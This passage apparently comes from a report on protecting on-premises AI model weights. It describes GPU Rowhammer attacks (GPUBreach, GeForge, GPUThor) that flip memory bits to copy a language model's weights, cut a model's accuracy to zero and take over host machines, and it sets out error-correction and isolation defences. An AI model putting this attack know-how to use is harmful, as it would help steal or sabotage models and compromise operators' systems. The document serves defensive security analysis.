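The remedies in use by then mainly help customers of large clouds. A publisher whose model runs in the hospital's machine room has to choose between a physical safeguard at the site, a contract it can enforce, and keeping its most valuable weights elsewhere.

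### Corrupting GPU memory after the check

TEE.fail makes a false report look genuine, whereas Rowhammer attacks change the machine after it has produced a genuine report. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The attacker needs to run a program on the GPU but doesn't need physical access to it. The University of Toronto experiment that ruined a model with a single flipped bit was an early example.

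In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) at the same university used bit flips to change the tables that control which parts of GPU memory each program can use. Their program could then read and write all GPU memory. They copied a language model's weights and, in another test, cut an image model's accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by changing one instruction in a library. They also took control of the host computer.

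These experiments used an RTX A6000, a workstation card, with error correction switched off. Tom's Hardware reports in *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* that another attack, GeForge, also flipped bits on the RTX 3060. NVIDIA's main advice had been to switch error correction on. Error correction repairs one wrong bit in a small block of memory and detects two, but it can miss three.

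Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) overcame that defence in *GPUThor*. With error correction off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, compared with 16 in the first such attack. They also took control of a host through an A6000 with error correction on. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

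None of the four cards has a confidential mode. NVIDIA has supported one in hardware only since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). The GPUThor team found no flips on seven other types of GPU, including the L4, the L40 and the A30, but the H100 wasn't among them. The experiments are therefore a clear warning about shared workstation cards but weak evidence about the GPUs in the hospital's server or Cohere's vault. NVIDIA hasn't ruled out a risk to newer cards, and its earlier security notice included Hopper and its successor, Blackwell.

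In August 2026, OSG (2026), which supports shared research computing in the United States, passed on NVIDIA's updated advice that operators should combine error correction with limits on the GPU's access to host memory, watch for unusual memory errors, and use data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update alone doesn't fix the problem. A publisher can reduce the risk further by not sharing a GPU with anyone else's programs, because an attacker has to run code on the card to hammer its memory.
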